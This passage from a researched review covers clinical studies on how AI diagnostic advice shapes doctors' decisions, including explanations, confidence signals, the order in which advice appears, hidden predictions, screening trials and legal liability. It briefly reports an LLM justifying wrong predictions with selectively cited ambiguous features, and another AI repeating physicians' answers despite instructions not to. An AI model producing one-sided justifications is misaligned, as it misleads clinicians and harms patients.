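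| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

After adjustment, doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time when the assistant was hidden and 55.8% when it was visible. The trial was too small to show whether this difference was real, as the plausible range runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 37. If the estimate is about right, about 70% of the agreement when the assistant was visible would have occurred even if the doctors hadn't seen the suggestions.

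Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised agreement by about as much when they were wrong (17 points) as when they were right (18 points). This suggests that the doctors weren't very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and gained mainly because the assistant was right more often than wrong. A rough calculation from the small counts suggests that seeing the suggestions also led doctors to miss some diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. When the assistant was wrong, doctors working alone got about 14 of 47 cases right, compared with about 6 of 51 for doctors who could see its answer.

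Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with the hardest cases and may have done harm with the easiest. But they measured difficulty by how often doctors without help got a case wrong, and on average only three such doctors saw each case. A case could therefore look hard by chance, and other doctors would then do better on it even if the assistant had no effect. The real pattern is probably weaker than the one they found.

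The doctors and the hidden assistant probably shared some mistakes because they worked from the same conversation. If a doctor never asked about the patient's legs, neither the doctor nor the assistant would learn about a swollen calf.

The visible assistant could have improved the doctors' questions by suggesting ones they hadn't considered. It could also have narrowed them by making one diagnosis seem settled early. If the visible assistant had drawn out much more useful information, its own diagnoses should also have improved. They were right in 64% of consultations when it was visible and 61% when it was hidden, a difference too small to show a clear improvement.

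Cusacovich and colleagues report no measure of what the doctors asked. They found only that consultations with the assistant lasted an average of 35 seconds (10.7%) longer, which the doctors may have spent asking more questions or reading the screen. The published data cover all 260 consultations, and the researchers used transcripts to check whether the simulated patients had kept to their role. Sorting the questions in those transcripts by diagnosis would show whether doctors stopped asking about other illnesses once the assistant had ranked one first.

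## Experiments that change how the advice is given

The doctors in the Madrid trial saw a list of diagnoses with suggested questions beside it. Other experiments have tested software that gives reasons, gives a confidence level, waits until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, or withholds answers that are probably wrong. Researchers have also tested displays that summarise a patient's findings without recommending anything. These studies mostly recorded what clinicians decided, not what they looked for, so the results show how much wrong advice in each form harms their decisions and how much good advice they disregard when they become warier.

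### What an explanation adds

An explanation can help a doctor check an answer. If the software suggests pneumonia because of a shadow in the right lung, she can look for the shadow on the X-ray. But an explanation that lists only reasons in favour of the diagnosis also gives her the results of a one-sided search.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, photographs of similar cases, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images.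 The table shows how far each format moved accuracy, in percentage points, from what people achieved without AI:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, the explanation helps overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

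The LLM had to justify whatever the AI had predicted. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the LLM wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented features, but often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present. This is much like selective search, except that the LLM selected the evidence. Lay readers had little chance of noticing. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that these readers found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

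Medical students reacted similarly. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues asked 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital to estimate probabilities for 15 cases each, before and after advice from GPT-4, and paid them for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and Khanna and colleagues put the net benefit of explanations at 3.2 points. That figure is 73.4% of 4.3, so it seems to leave out the harm from explanations of wrong advice. Subtracting that harm leaves about 1.9 points.

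Explained advice raised the accuracy of students who were unsure beforehand by 13.8 points when it was right and cut it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. It had little effect on confident students. Khanna and colleagues also inferred how reliable the students thought the AI was from how far they shifted. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were right 88% of the time when its advice was good and 79% when its advice was bad. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they overestimated the AI's reliability in both cases.

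### Explanations for people who can check them

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases for each image. According to Columbia DBMI, their accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. But working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Columbia DBMI also reports that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

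The physicians lost far more by rejecting good advice. With the AI's help, they put the right disease first in about 33% of cases, although its prediction was right for roughly 79% of the images. Explanations didn't solve this problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make physicians' confidence better match whether they were right, as one would hope if physicians were using them to check the AI's predictions.

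*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of LLM advice. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a scan and a few lines of text. One group worked without LLM advice. The other groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a "chain of thought" that set out the reasoning step by step.

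| | LLM's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists gave the LLM's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the LLM's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning.

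The step-by-step group also received slightly better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found that group ahead. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The groups then scored 90%, 96% and 94%, in the order of the table. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases in which the format mattered most. It is still the fairer way to isolate the effect of an explanation, because it also removes the cases in which the groups received different answers.

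The ranked list did surprisingly badly. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on it in 80% of cases, but when the first entry was wrong, most radiologists gave that entry anyway. In Kostopoulou's trial, the GPs who did better with a list saw the diagnoses in random order, so nothing marked one as the answer. Still, the list's first entry was wrong in seven cases, while the bare diagnosis was wrong in five, and some of those seven cases may have misled radiologists even without AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues counted every match with the LLM's diagnosis as following it, even if the radiologist would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

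Other results with specialists are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy when the AI explained its advice and 79.9% when it didn't, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions and found that more detail did not always improve trust or accuracy.

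An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that the reader can check against the patient's record. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who read in an AI's analysis that the patient had a fever. The physician told the AI that the case gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A lay person told that a mole looks asymmetrical has no such number to check. The studies by Xu, Khanna, Spitzer and their colleagues recorded people's answers or confidence, but not whether they went back to the image or the notes, so a doctor who rejected a bad explanation may have checked it or may already have known the answer.

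### The same result from an AI and a dipstick

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested whether physicians give less weight to a result because it comes from an AI. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge how likely it was that invented patients had a urinary tract infection. The physicians then saw a positive or negative result from either an AI tool or a dipstick, a strip dipped in urine to check for signs of infection. The researchers told them that each method detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one.

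A positive result is therefore twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), and a negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%). A physician who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever method produced the result.

The physicians moved by an average of 18.5 points after the dipstick and 10.9 after the AI. About a third of those with the AI barely moved in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, it made no detectable difference whether chest X-ray advice came from an AI or an experienced radiologist. The dipstick may have moved physicians more because they use it every day, rather than because they object to AI.

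Huang and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to use good information, but the physicians may have had good reason for it. The AI worked partly from the patient's history, and the physicians had already considered the patient's age, other illnesses and current drugs in their first estimate, whereas the dipstick result was new. A careful physician should therefore revise that estimate somewhat less after the AI's result, to avoid counting the same facts twice.

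The second part of the experiment makes this reading less likely. Huang and colleagues showed physicians an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. They told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others that it had not. Both groups changed their judgments by almost exactly the same amount. Physicians were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after two positive results than after a positive AI result alone, even when the dipstick added no new information, which means they were counting the same evidence twice.

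The physicians who used the AI's results gave positive ones about the right weight but negative ones too little, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. All the patients had symptoms of an infection, so this looks like confirmation bias, with physicians accepting the AI when it supported the obvious diagnosis and discounting it when it didn't. Huang and colleagues suggest more simply that physicians would make the same mistake if they didn't realise that a negative result is more informative than a positive one, and adjusted their estimate of the chance of infection equally for both. Studying physicians who initially thought an infection unlikely could separate the explanations, because confirmation bias should lead them to underrate positive results instead.

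Huang and colleagues also asked whether physicians would send the urine for further testing, so theirs is one of the few experiments to record a decision about search. But because a urine culture can either confirm an infection or rule it out, the answers can show whether physicians searched less, not whether they searched selectively. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an online strep throat experiment that also measured testing. Doctors trusted a familiar scoring system slightly more than two AI displays. Greater agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust and more testing, so agreement evidently doesn't always make doctors stop looking. But the AI in that experiment was always right, so the results can't show whether the extra tests would have caught a mistake.

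### Showing how reliable the answer is

One approach to helping doctors know when to doubt advice is to show them probabilities instead of a single answer. In a study by Khanna and colleagues, probabilities swayed students less than a single recommended diagnosis did, but explanations made both more persuasive.

Qazi and colleagues tried a stronger signal in their trial with ChatGPT-5.1, in which half the advice contained planted errors. The group given the signal saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, then a score and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. The researchers based both on the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. According to the trial's registry record, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

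The signal's benefit was 7.6 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. The overall average doesn't show whether an orange light also made physicians doubt good advice.

Qazi and colleagues call the signal a nudge, meaning a small change in presentation that steers people without forcing them. It also gave the physicians new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three more AI systems, so they could have rejected any advice with a red light without looking at the case again. That may be a good way to prevent errors, but it isn't the same as getting doctors to check the advice themselves. The signal should also work less well in practice, because other LLMs will probably spot a planted mistake more readily than one they would have made themselves.

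The score is a weak measure of how physicians weighed the evidence. They listed findings for and against each diagnosis and earned one point for each correct finding, but the best final diagnosis was worth 18 points. A physician could therefore gain far more by switching to the right diagnosis than by noticing evidence against the wrong one.

### Who gives the first opinion

Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's should protect their own judgment. Designers call this kind of step cognitive forcing. But earlier research reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it can make people less willing to accept an AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right.

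Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own answer. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when a written explanation came first. Extra thinking time can't easily explain the result, since everyone answered twice. Those who saw the suggestion first had to reconsider their answer after the researchers hid the suggestion.

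Everett and colleagues found no disadvantage to showing physicians the AI's analysis first. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, the AI analysed each case before the physician did. In the other, physicians answered first using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary sources, 82% after the AI's second opinion and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (plausible range 1.1 to 16).

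These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. If people defer more to an AI that gives its advice first, they will do worse when it is wrong and better when it is right. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, and their AI scored well above the physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. They did not separately compare the two orders for cases in which the AI was wrong, where physicians should have done better if they went first.

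The comparison also changed both when the AI gave its opinion and whether it had seen the physician's answers first. Physicians who answered first showed their answers to the AI, and it copied them. Bihorac's figures on how often the AI repeated physicians' diagnoses come from this trial. The AI's next steps also overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers and in 24% when it hadn't. The second opinion may therefore have helped less because it was less independent, not because it came second. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to ignore the physician's answers, but that evidently wasn't enough. Withholding those answers until the AI had finished its own analysis would have separated the two effects.

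Even so, the second opinion helped more often than it hurt. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They stayed the same in most of the other cases, which may mean that the physician was already right or that good advice went unused.

The physicians had the history, examination and test results from the start, so the trial could not measure what information they would have looked for. It did score the evidence they listed for and against each diagnosis, and seeing the AI first made almost no difference to that score (0.4 points). This is some evidence that seeing the AI first did not make their reasoning more one-sided. But the score combined both kinds of evidence, so a physician who listed one more finding for a diagnosis and one fewer against it could have received the same total.

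### Hiding answers that are probably wrong

Software could also withhold its least reliable answers, a method called selective prediction. Designers of such software usually assume that a doctor who receives no answer will decide as she would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, using real cases of acute respiratory failure like those in Jabbour's earlier experiment on biased AI.

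Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians decided on treatment for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and put the message "the model defers to you" in its place. The table covers only the conditions for which they judged a prediction potentially harmful:

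| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatment that wrong predictions had caused. But clinicians still missed about as many patients who needed treatment as when they saw wrong predictions, and clearly more than when they worked without AI. Overall accuracy was 55% with hidden predictions and 62% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

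Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Everyone in the group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people can tick a box and still not act on it. The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the hidden one. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" has an explanation for the breathlessness and may not think hard about pneumonia. Similarly, Lyell's students checked the drug that the software had flagged and neglected the one it hadn't.

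Neither explanation requires clinicians to have looked at less evidence, and the experiment recorded only their decisions. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions, which doesn't suggest they felt reassured. Because everyone worked without AI first, tiredness may also have contributed to the errors in the later cases. But tiredness can't explain the difference in unnecessary treatment between the two AI groups, because both saw their cases at the same stage.

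The 181 clinicians who had never used decision support in practice failed to treat 13 percentage points more often when the AI withheld predictions than when they worked alone. Among the 78 who had used it, the increase was only 2 percentage points. Experience may teach clinicians what a withheld prediction means, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically.

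The researchers in this experiment used the correct diagnoses to decide which of the software's predictions to hide, so the hiding was unrealistically accurate. They hid all the wrong predictions, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were right. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Suppose 10 of its 100 predictions are wrong, and it hides 8 of these along with 12 correct ones. Doctors would still see 2 wrong predictions, and 60% of the hidden ones would have been correct.

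### Information without a recommendation

If a suggested diagnosis steers the search for evidence, the software could organise the facts without it. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained to treat severe injuries. Each watched 12 simulated emergencies in which a voice reported a child's injuries and examination findings for about a minute and a half. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

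Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display gathered the important findings as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, the display also gave two recommendations at the end. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high as without AI (0.79 to 1.98), an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so these results don't show that a summary is worse than a recommendation, let alone useless.

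The recommendations can't explain most of the improvement. Many clinicians chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation had appeared. In the cases with recommendations, 64% of these early answers were right, compared with 55% with the summary alone and 56% without AI, even though the display up to then was the same as with the summary alone. The 64% is two or three points too high because clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer no longer count as having answered early. Chance or the mix of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference.

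The recommendations came too late to change many minds. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When clinicians did see one, they usually kept their answer:

| Answer before the recommendation appeared | Recommendation | Clinician changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 (6%) |
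| Wrong | Also wrong | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The late recommendations did little harm, but the clinicians ignored most of the good advice that would have corrected them. The last row looks like false confirmation, though the experiment can't show how many of those 27 mistakes the clinicians would have corrected without a recommendation. One emergency doctor described the recommendations as mostly "confirming what I planned already", but said disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it made the doctor stop and think.

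Everyone heard the same findings in the same order, so this experiment could not detect a one-sided search either. It did record how much evidence clinicians heard before answering. In about half the decisions, they gave a first answer after the ambulance report and first vital signs, before hearing the physical examination findings. Neither AI display made them answer detectably sooner or later, so in this experiment the habit of deciding early did not come from the AI.

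### Giving the case against the AI's own answer

Software that suggests pneumonia could also show the doctor contrary evidence, such as the swollen calf. This would address confirmation bias more directly than a traffic light or a delay. Everett and colleagues' system came closest to doing this. After the physician and the AI had each analysed a case, the system could produce a table of every diagnosis either had proposed, with a short note on the evidence for and against each.

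The trial can't show whether those notes helped, because no group used the AI without them. Goh and colleagues had earlier given physicians ordinary GPT-4 for the same cases and found no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues credit the difference between the two results to their collaborative design. But their physicians also had more experience with AI (8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and a researcher showed them how to paste in the whole case, whereas many of Goh's physicians had typed short queries or summaries. Giving the AI all the facts may have mattered as much as seeing its criticisms.

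The system also failed to show the table in 10% of the cases in which the physician went first. Time may be another obstacle. Mastrianni and colleagues mention an earlier design that displayed published research supporting or refuting an AI's suggestion, and emergency physicians worried that they wouldn't have time to read the research.

A search for evidence against a diagnosis can be as one-sided as a search for evidence supporting it. In Xu and colleagues' study, an LLM that had to justify a wrong answer found ambiguous features to support it. An LLM told to argue against a correct diagnosis could probably find ambiguous features that seem to contradict it. A doctor would then need to judge the objections as carefully as the original advice.

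## Interviews, surveys and evidence from clinical practice

Clinicians can describe in interviews how they think AI advice affects them, though people are often wrong about their own habits. Patient outcomes are better evidence of whether a system does more good than harm, but they don't show how clinicians searched for information.

### What doctors fear and how they react

Buck, Doctor and colleagues (2022), in *General Practitioners' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems*, interviewed 18 German GPs about AI in diagnosis. One feared that GPs might not consider other diagnoses after receiving an AI's suggestions, and another worried about being put on completely the wrong track. Of the 57 statements coded as concerns, 24 were about this kind of bias, more than were about misuse of data or about being replaced.

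These fears were mostly predictions, because only four of the 18 had used an AI system. One GP predicted that the AI would instead recommend too many tests, including some he would put last. Both predictions could come true for the same patient if the GP ordered every test for the suggested illness and none for the others.

Clinicians who tried out a real system were less compliant than the GPs expected. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 American intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients with sepsis, using data from real hospital records. They decided on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the first patient alone and for the other three with an AI's recommendation. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups:

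| Response | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts, such as the fluids but not the drug, and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely for some patients and overruled it for others |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of the decisions they made with its advice, and in 33% of those they made without seeing it. There were only 24 unaided decisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

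The AI's advice sometimes changed how clinicians felt about a decision without changing the decision itself. One who had ignored the AI throughout said its agreement "made me feel better about that decision". More often, the AI's disagreement left such clinicians with doubts. One said it had "made me question more than I would've", but still gave the fluids they had already planned to give.

Disagreement with the AI could also lead clinicians to search more widely. One physician said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound. Another clinician decided to follow the AI and start a blood-pressure drug, then looked at the data again, noticed that the patient had not yet received any fluids, and decided to give some as well.

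A doctor who agrees with the AI might instead check less than she would have without it, but Sivaraman and colleagues couldn't test this because participants couldn't examine the patients. The researchers also chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done, so disagreement was probably more common in the study than it would be on a ward.

The clinicians rated the cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the AI's fullest display than when they worked alone. The researchers suggest that the extra information gave them more to consider. This counts against the idea that advice always makes people think less. However, all the clinicians worked without AI first and saw the fullest display last, so tiredness may also have raised the ratings.

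### Green labels in a Danish eye clinic

Ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark have used AI since 2018 to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Each patient has five photographs taken of each eye. The software outlines tiny bulges in the blood vessels and spots of bleeding, then labels each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many it finds. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven of the doctors for *If I Had All the Time in the World* and watched three of them at work for about four hours each.

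When all ten of a patient's photographs were labelled green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each one instead of 15. This is unusually direct evidence of reduced search in a working clinic, but it probably overstates the effect of the labels. Healthy eyes have less to examine, so doctors would presumably go through those photographs faster even without AI, and the researchers had no comparison without AI.

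The doctors' own accounts suggest that the labels did matter. One said that he looked through all the photographs but went slightly faster when they were all green. Another, who was critical of the software and wasn't sure what determined the colours, said that they didn't matter "unless it's all green", in which case he went through quickly.

Going faster is reasonable if the doctor is looking only for signs of retinopathy and the software is good at finding them. But the photographs can also show other diseases, such as glaucoma or a tumour, which the software isn't designed to detect. A green label is no evidence against these diseases, yet a doctor who speeds up because of it has less time to notice them. One ophthalmologist recalled a photograph with a large tumour that the software had labelled green. Someone evidently noticed that tumour, but the doctors couldn't have told the interviewers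 about any they had overlooked.

Bach and colleagues then showed six ophthalmologists, five of them from the first group, a prototype designed to reduce anchoring. It hid the labels until the doctor had recorded an assessment. It prompted doctors who found an abnormality to explain why. If a doctor found no abnormality but the AI did, it displayed the AI's finding.

Three of the six expected this to make diagnoses more accurate but slower, while the other three didn't think their accuracy could improve. Two doctors who used the labels to save time disliked having them hidden. The other four didn't mind, mainly because they ignored the labels or looked at the original photographs first. Four thought seeing what they might have missed would be the most useful feature, though some felt the software would be checking up on them, which one doctor compared to a janitor lecturing an executive.

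The main objection to the prototype was the time it would take. One doctor said it would be the optimal way to work "if I had all the time in the world". She also saw an advantage in bias, because a preliminary answer helped her use her limited time with a patient. The researchers asked only for opinions and did not test whether the prototype improved diagnoses.

Hiding the labels seems the most likely of the three features to help doctors find a tumour, because they would have to examine every photograph without knowing that the software had found nothing. But when neither the doctor nor the AI found signs of retinopathy, the prototype displayed a message saying so. The researchers included it because doctors had said such agreement was comforting. If both had missed the same bleeding, the message would be false confirmation.

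### More cancers found in screening

The strongest evidence that AI advice can help patients despite these risks comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination. Sánchez gives these results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
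| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings include some that radiologists missed and some that grew quickly after a clear result. If AI had made radiologists much more likely to miss cancers overall, the number of these cancers should have risen. It was slightly lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about 32 extra cancers between screenings per 100,000 women.

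Even a clear fall in that number would not rule out bias in individual cases. Per 100,000 women, radiologists found about 140 more cancers with AI support. They might have found 140 that standard reading would have missed and lost none, or they might have found 180 and missed 40 that standard reading would have caught, because a low score from the software reassured them about a shadow they would otherwise have followed up. The experiment by Taib and colleagues makes some losses plausible, but each woman in MASAI had her mammogram read by only one of the two methods, so the trial can't identify the women who would have done better with the other.

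MASAI also tested a whole way of working, so it can't show how the same radiologist would have read the same mammogram without the software's advice. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, which means the comparison method used much more of radiologists' time.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Adding the first two rows of the table gives 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without, although two randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number. Standard reading would probably have found some of the extra cancers at a later screening, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

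AI might also affect how doctors search when they don't have it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, software that points out growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But after doctors in another study began using such software routinely, their detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. They may have become used to waiting for the software to point out growths. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

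### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor may also follow an AI's advice, or order more tests after it, because she is afraid of being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran and published in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist or when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

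The radiologist was wrong in both cases, so the study measured the penalty for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court over it. But when she decides, she can't be certain whether the alarm is false, and ordering another scan is safer for her. Bernstein warns that this could lead to more unnecessary scans. For some patients, though, the scan would reveal a disease the radiologist had ruled out too quickly.

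If jurors are more lenient towards a doctor's mistake when the AI made it too, she has less legal reason to keep looking for evidence once the AI agrees with her. That is also when false confirmation is a danger. Some of the German GPs interviewed by Buck and colleagues already expected an AI to give them legal backing. However, the mock trials measured jurors' judgments and did not test whether doctors change how they search.

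The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association also wants developers and healthcare organisations to be accountable for their part. Shielding doctors could reduce unnecessary scans, but it might also give them less reason to check the AI's advice. Bettelheim reports that double-checking an AI's results may lower a doctor's legal risk, if she has time to do it.

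In England, a doctor could face blame for following an AI or for overruling it. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, advises clinicians to always check an AI's results before making a decision. Its guidance lists questions that a claim might raise, such as whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgment. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies, so a doctor generally isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. No court ruling has yet settled what this means for decisions made with AI.

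The instruction to check is sensible but vague. A doctor could follow it by retaking the breathless patient's temperature, without looking for a clot.

It is not clear whether any patient in England has brought a claim over AI advice. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could be held wholly liable for harm from faulty AI. But the example Patient Safety Learning (2026) repeats, in which an AI recommends too much of a blood thinner, is hypothetical.

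Such claims would be difficult to count. NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* records 15,236 new clinical claims in one year. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* is a freedom of information request for the yearly number of claims in which software, AI or other technology was a primary cause. The three causes in its title would cover a broken scanner or a lost file. But if a doctor missed a clot after a wrong AI suggestion, the claim would more naturally be classed as a failure to diagnose, so a search for those three causes could overlook it.

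### Why records seldom reveal a narrowed search

None of these interviews, trials or legal documents shows that a harmed patient's diagnosis was missed because AI advice had narrowed a clinician's search. In the closest case, the tumour in Aalborg, the software gave a diseased eye a green label, but the evidence does not show that the label led a doctor to overlook the disease.

Suppose the breathless patient goes home with antibiotics and returns a week later, when a scan reveals the clot. Her record from the first visit lists a fever, crackles in the lungs, a chest X-ray and a diagnosis of pneumonia. An investigator can tell from it that nobody ordered the scan that day, but not whether the doctor considered it, noticed the swollen calf and dismissed it, or would have ordered the scan without the software's suggestion. If the hospital didn't save that suggestion, the investigator may not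 know that AI was involved.

NHS Resolution advises healthcare organisations to record which AI tools and versions they used and when, and to help staff document their reasoning when they use AI. This would make it easier to connect a mistake with a piece of AI advice, but it wouldn't reveal questions the doctor never thought to ask. Doctors who write their notes after making a diagnosis may also leave out findings that no longer seem relevant, as Kostopoulou and colleagues suspected of the GPs in their study.

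Someone also has to notice a mistake before anyone can report it. According to the guidance, harm from an AI device may not become apparent for several years, and by then another hospital may be treating the patient. Even a system that performs poorly for many patients can escape notice. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that was already in use in hospitals when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed this, although a doctor at the bedside can recognise a wrong prediction for a particular patient.
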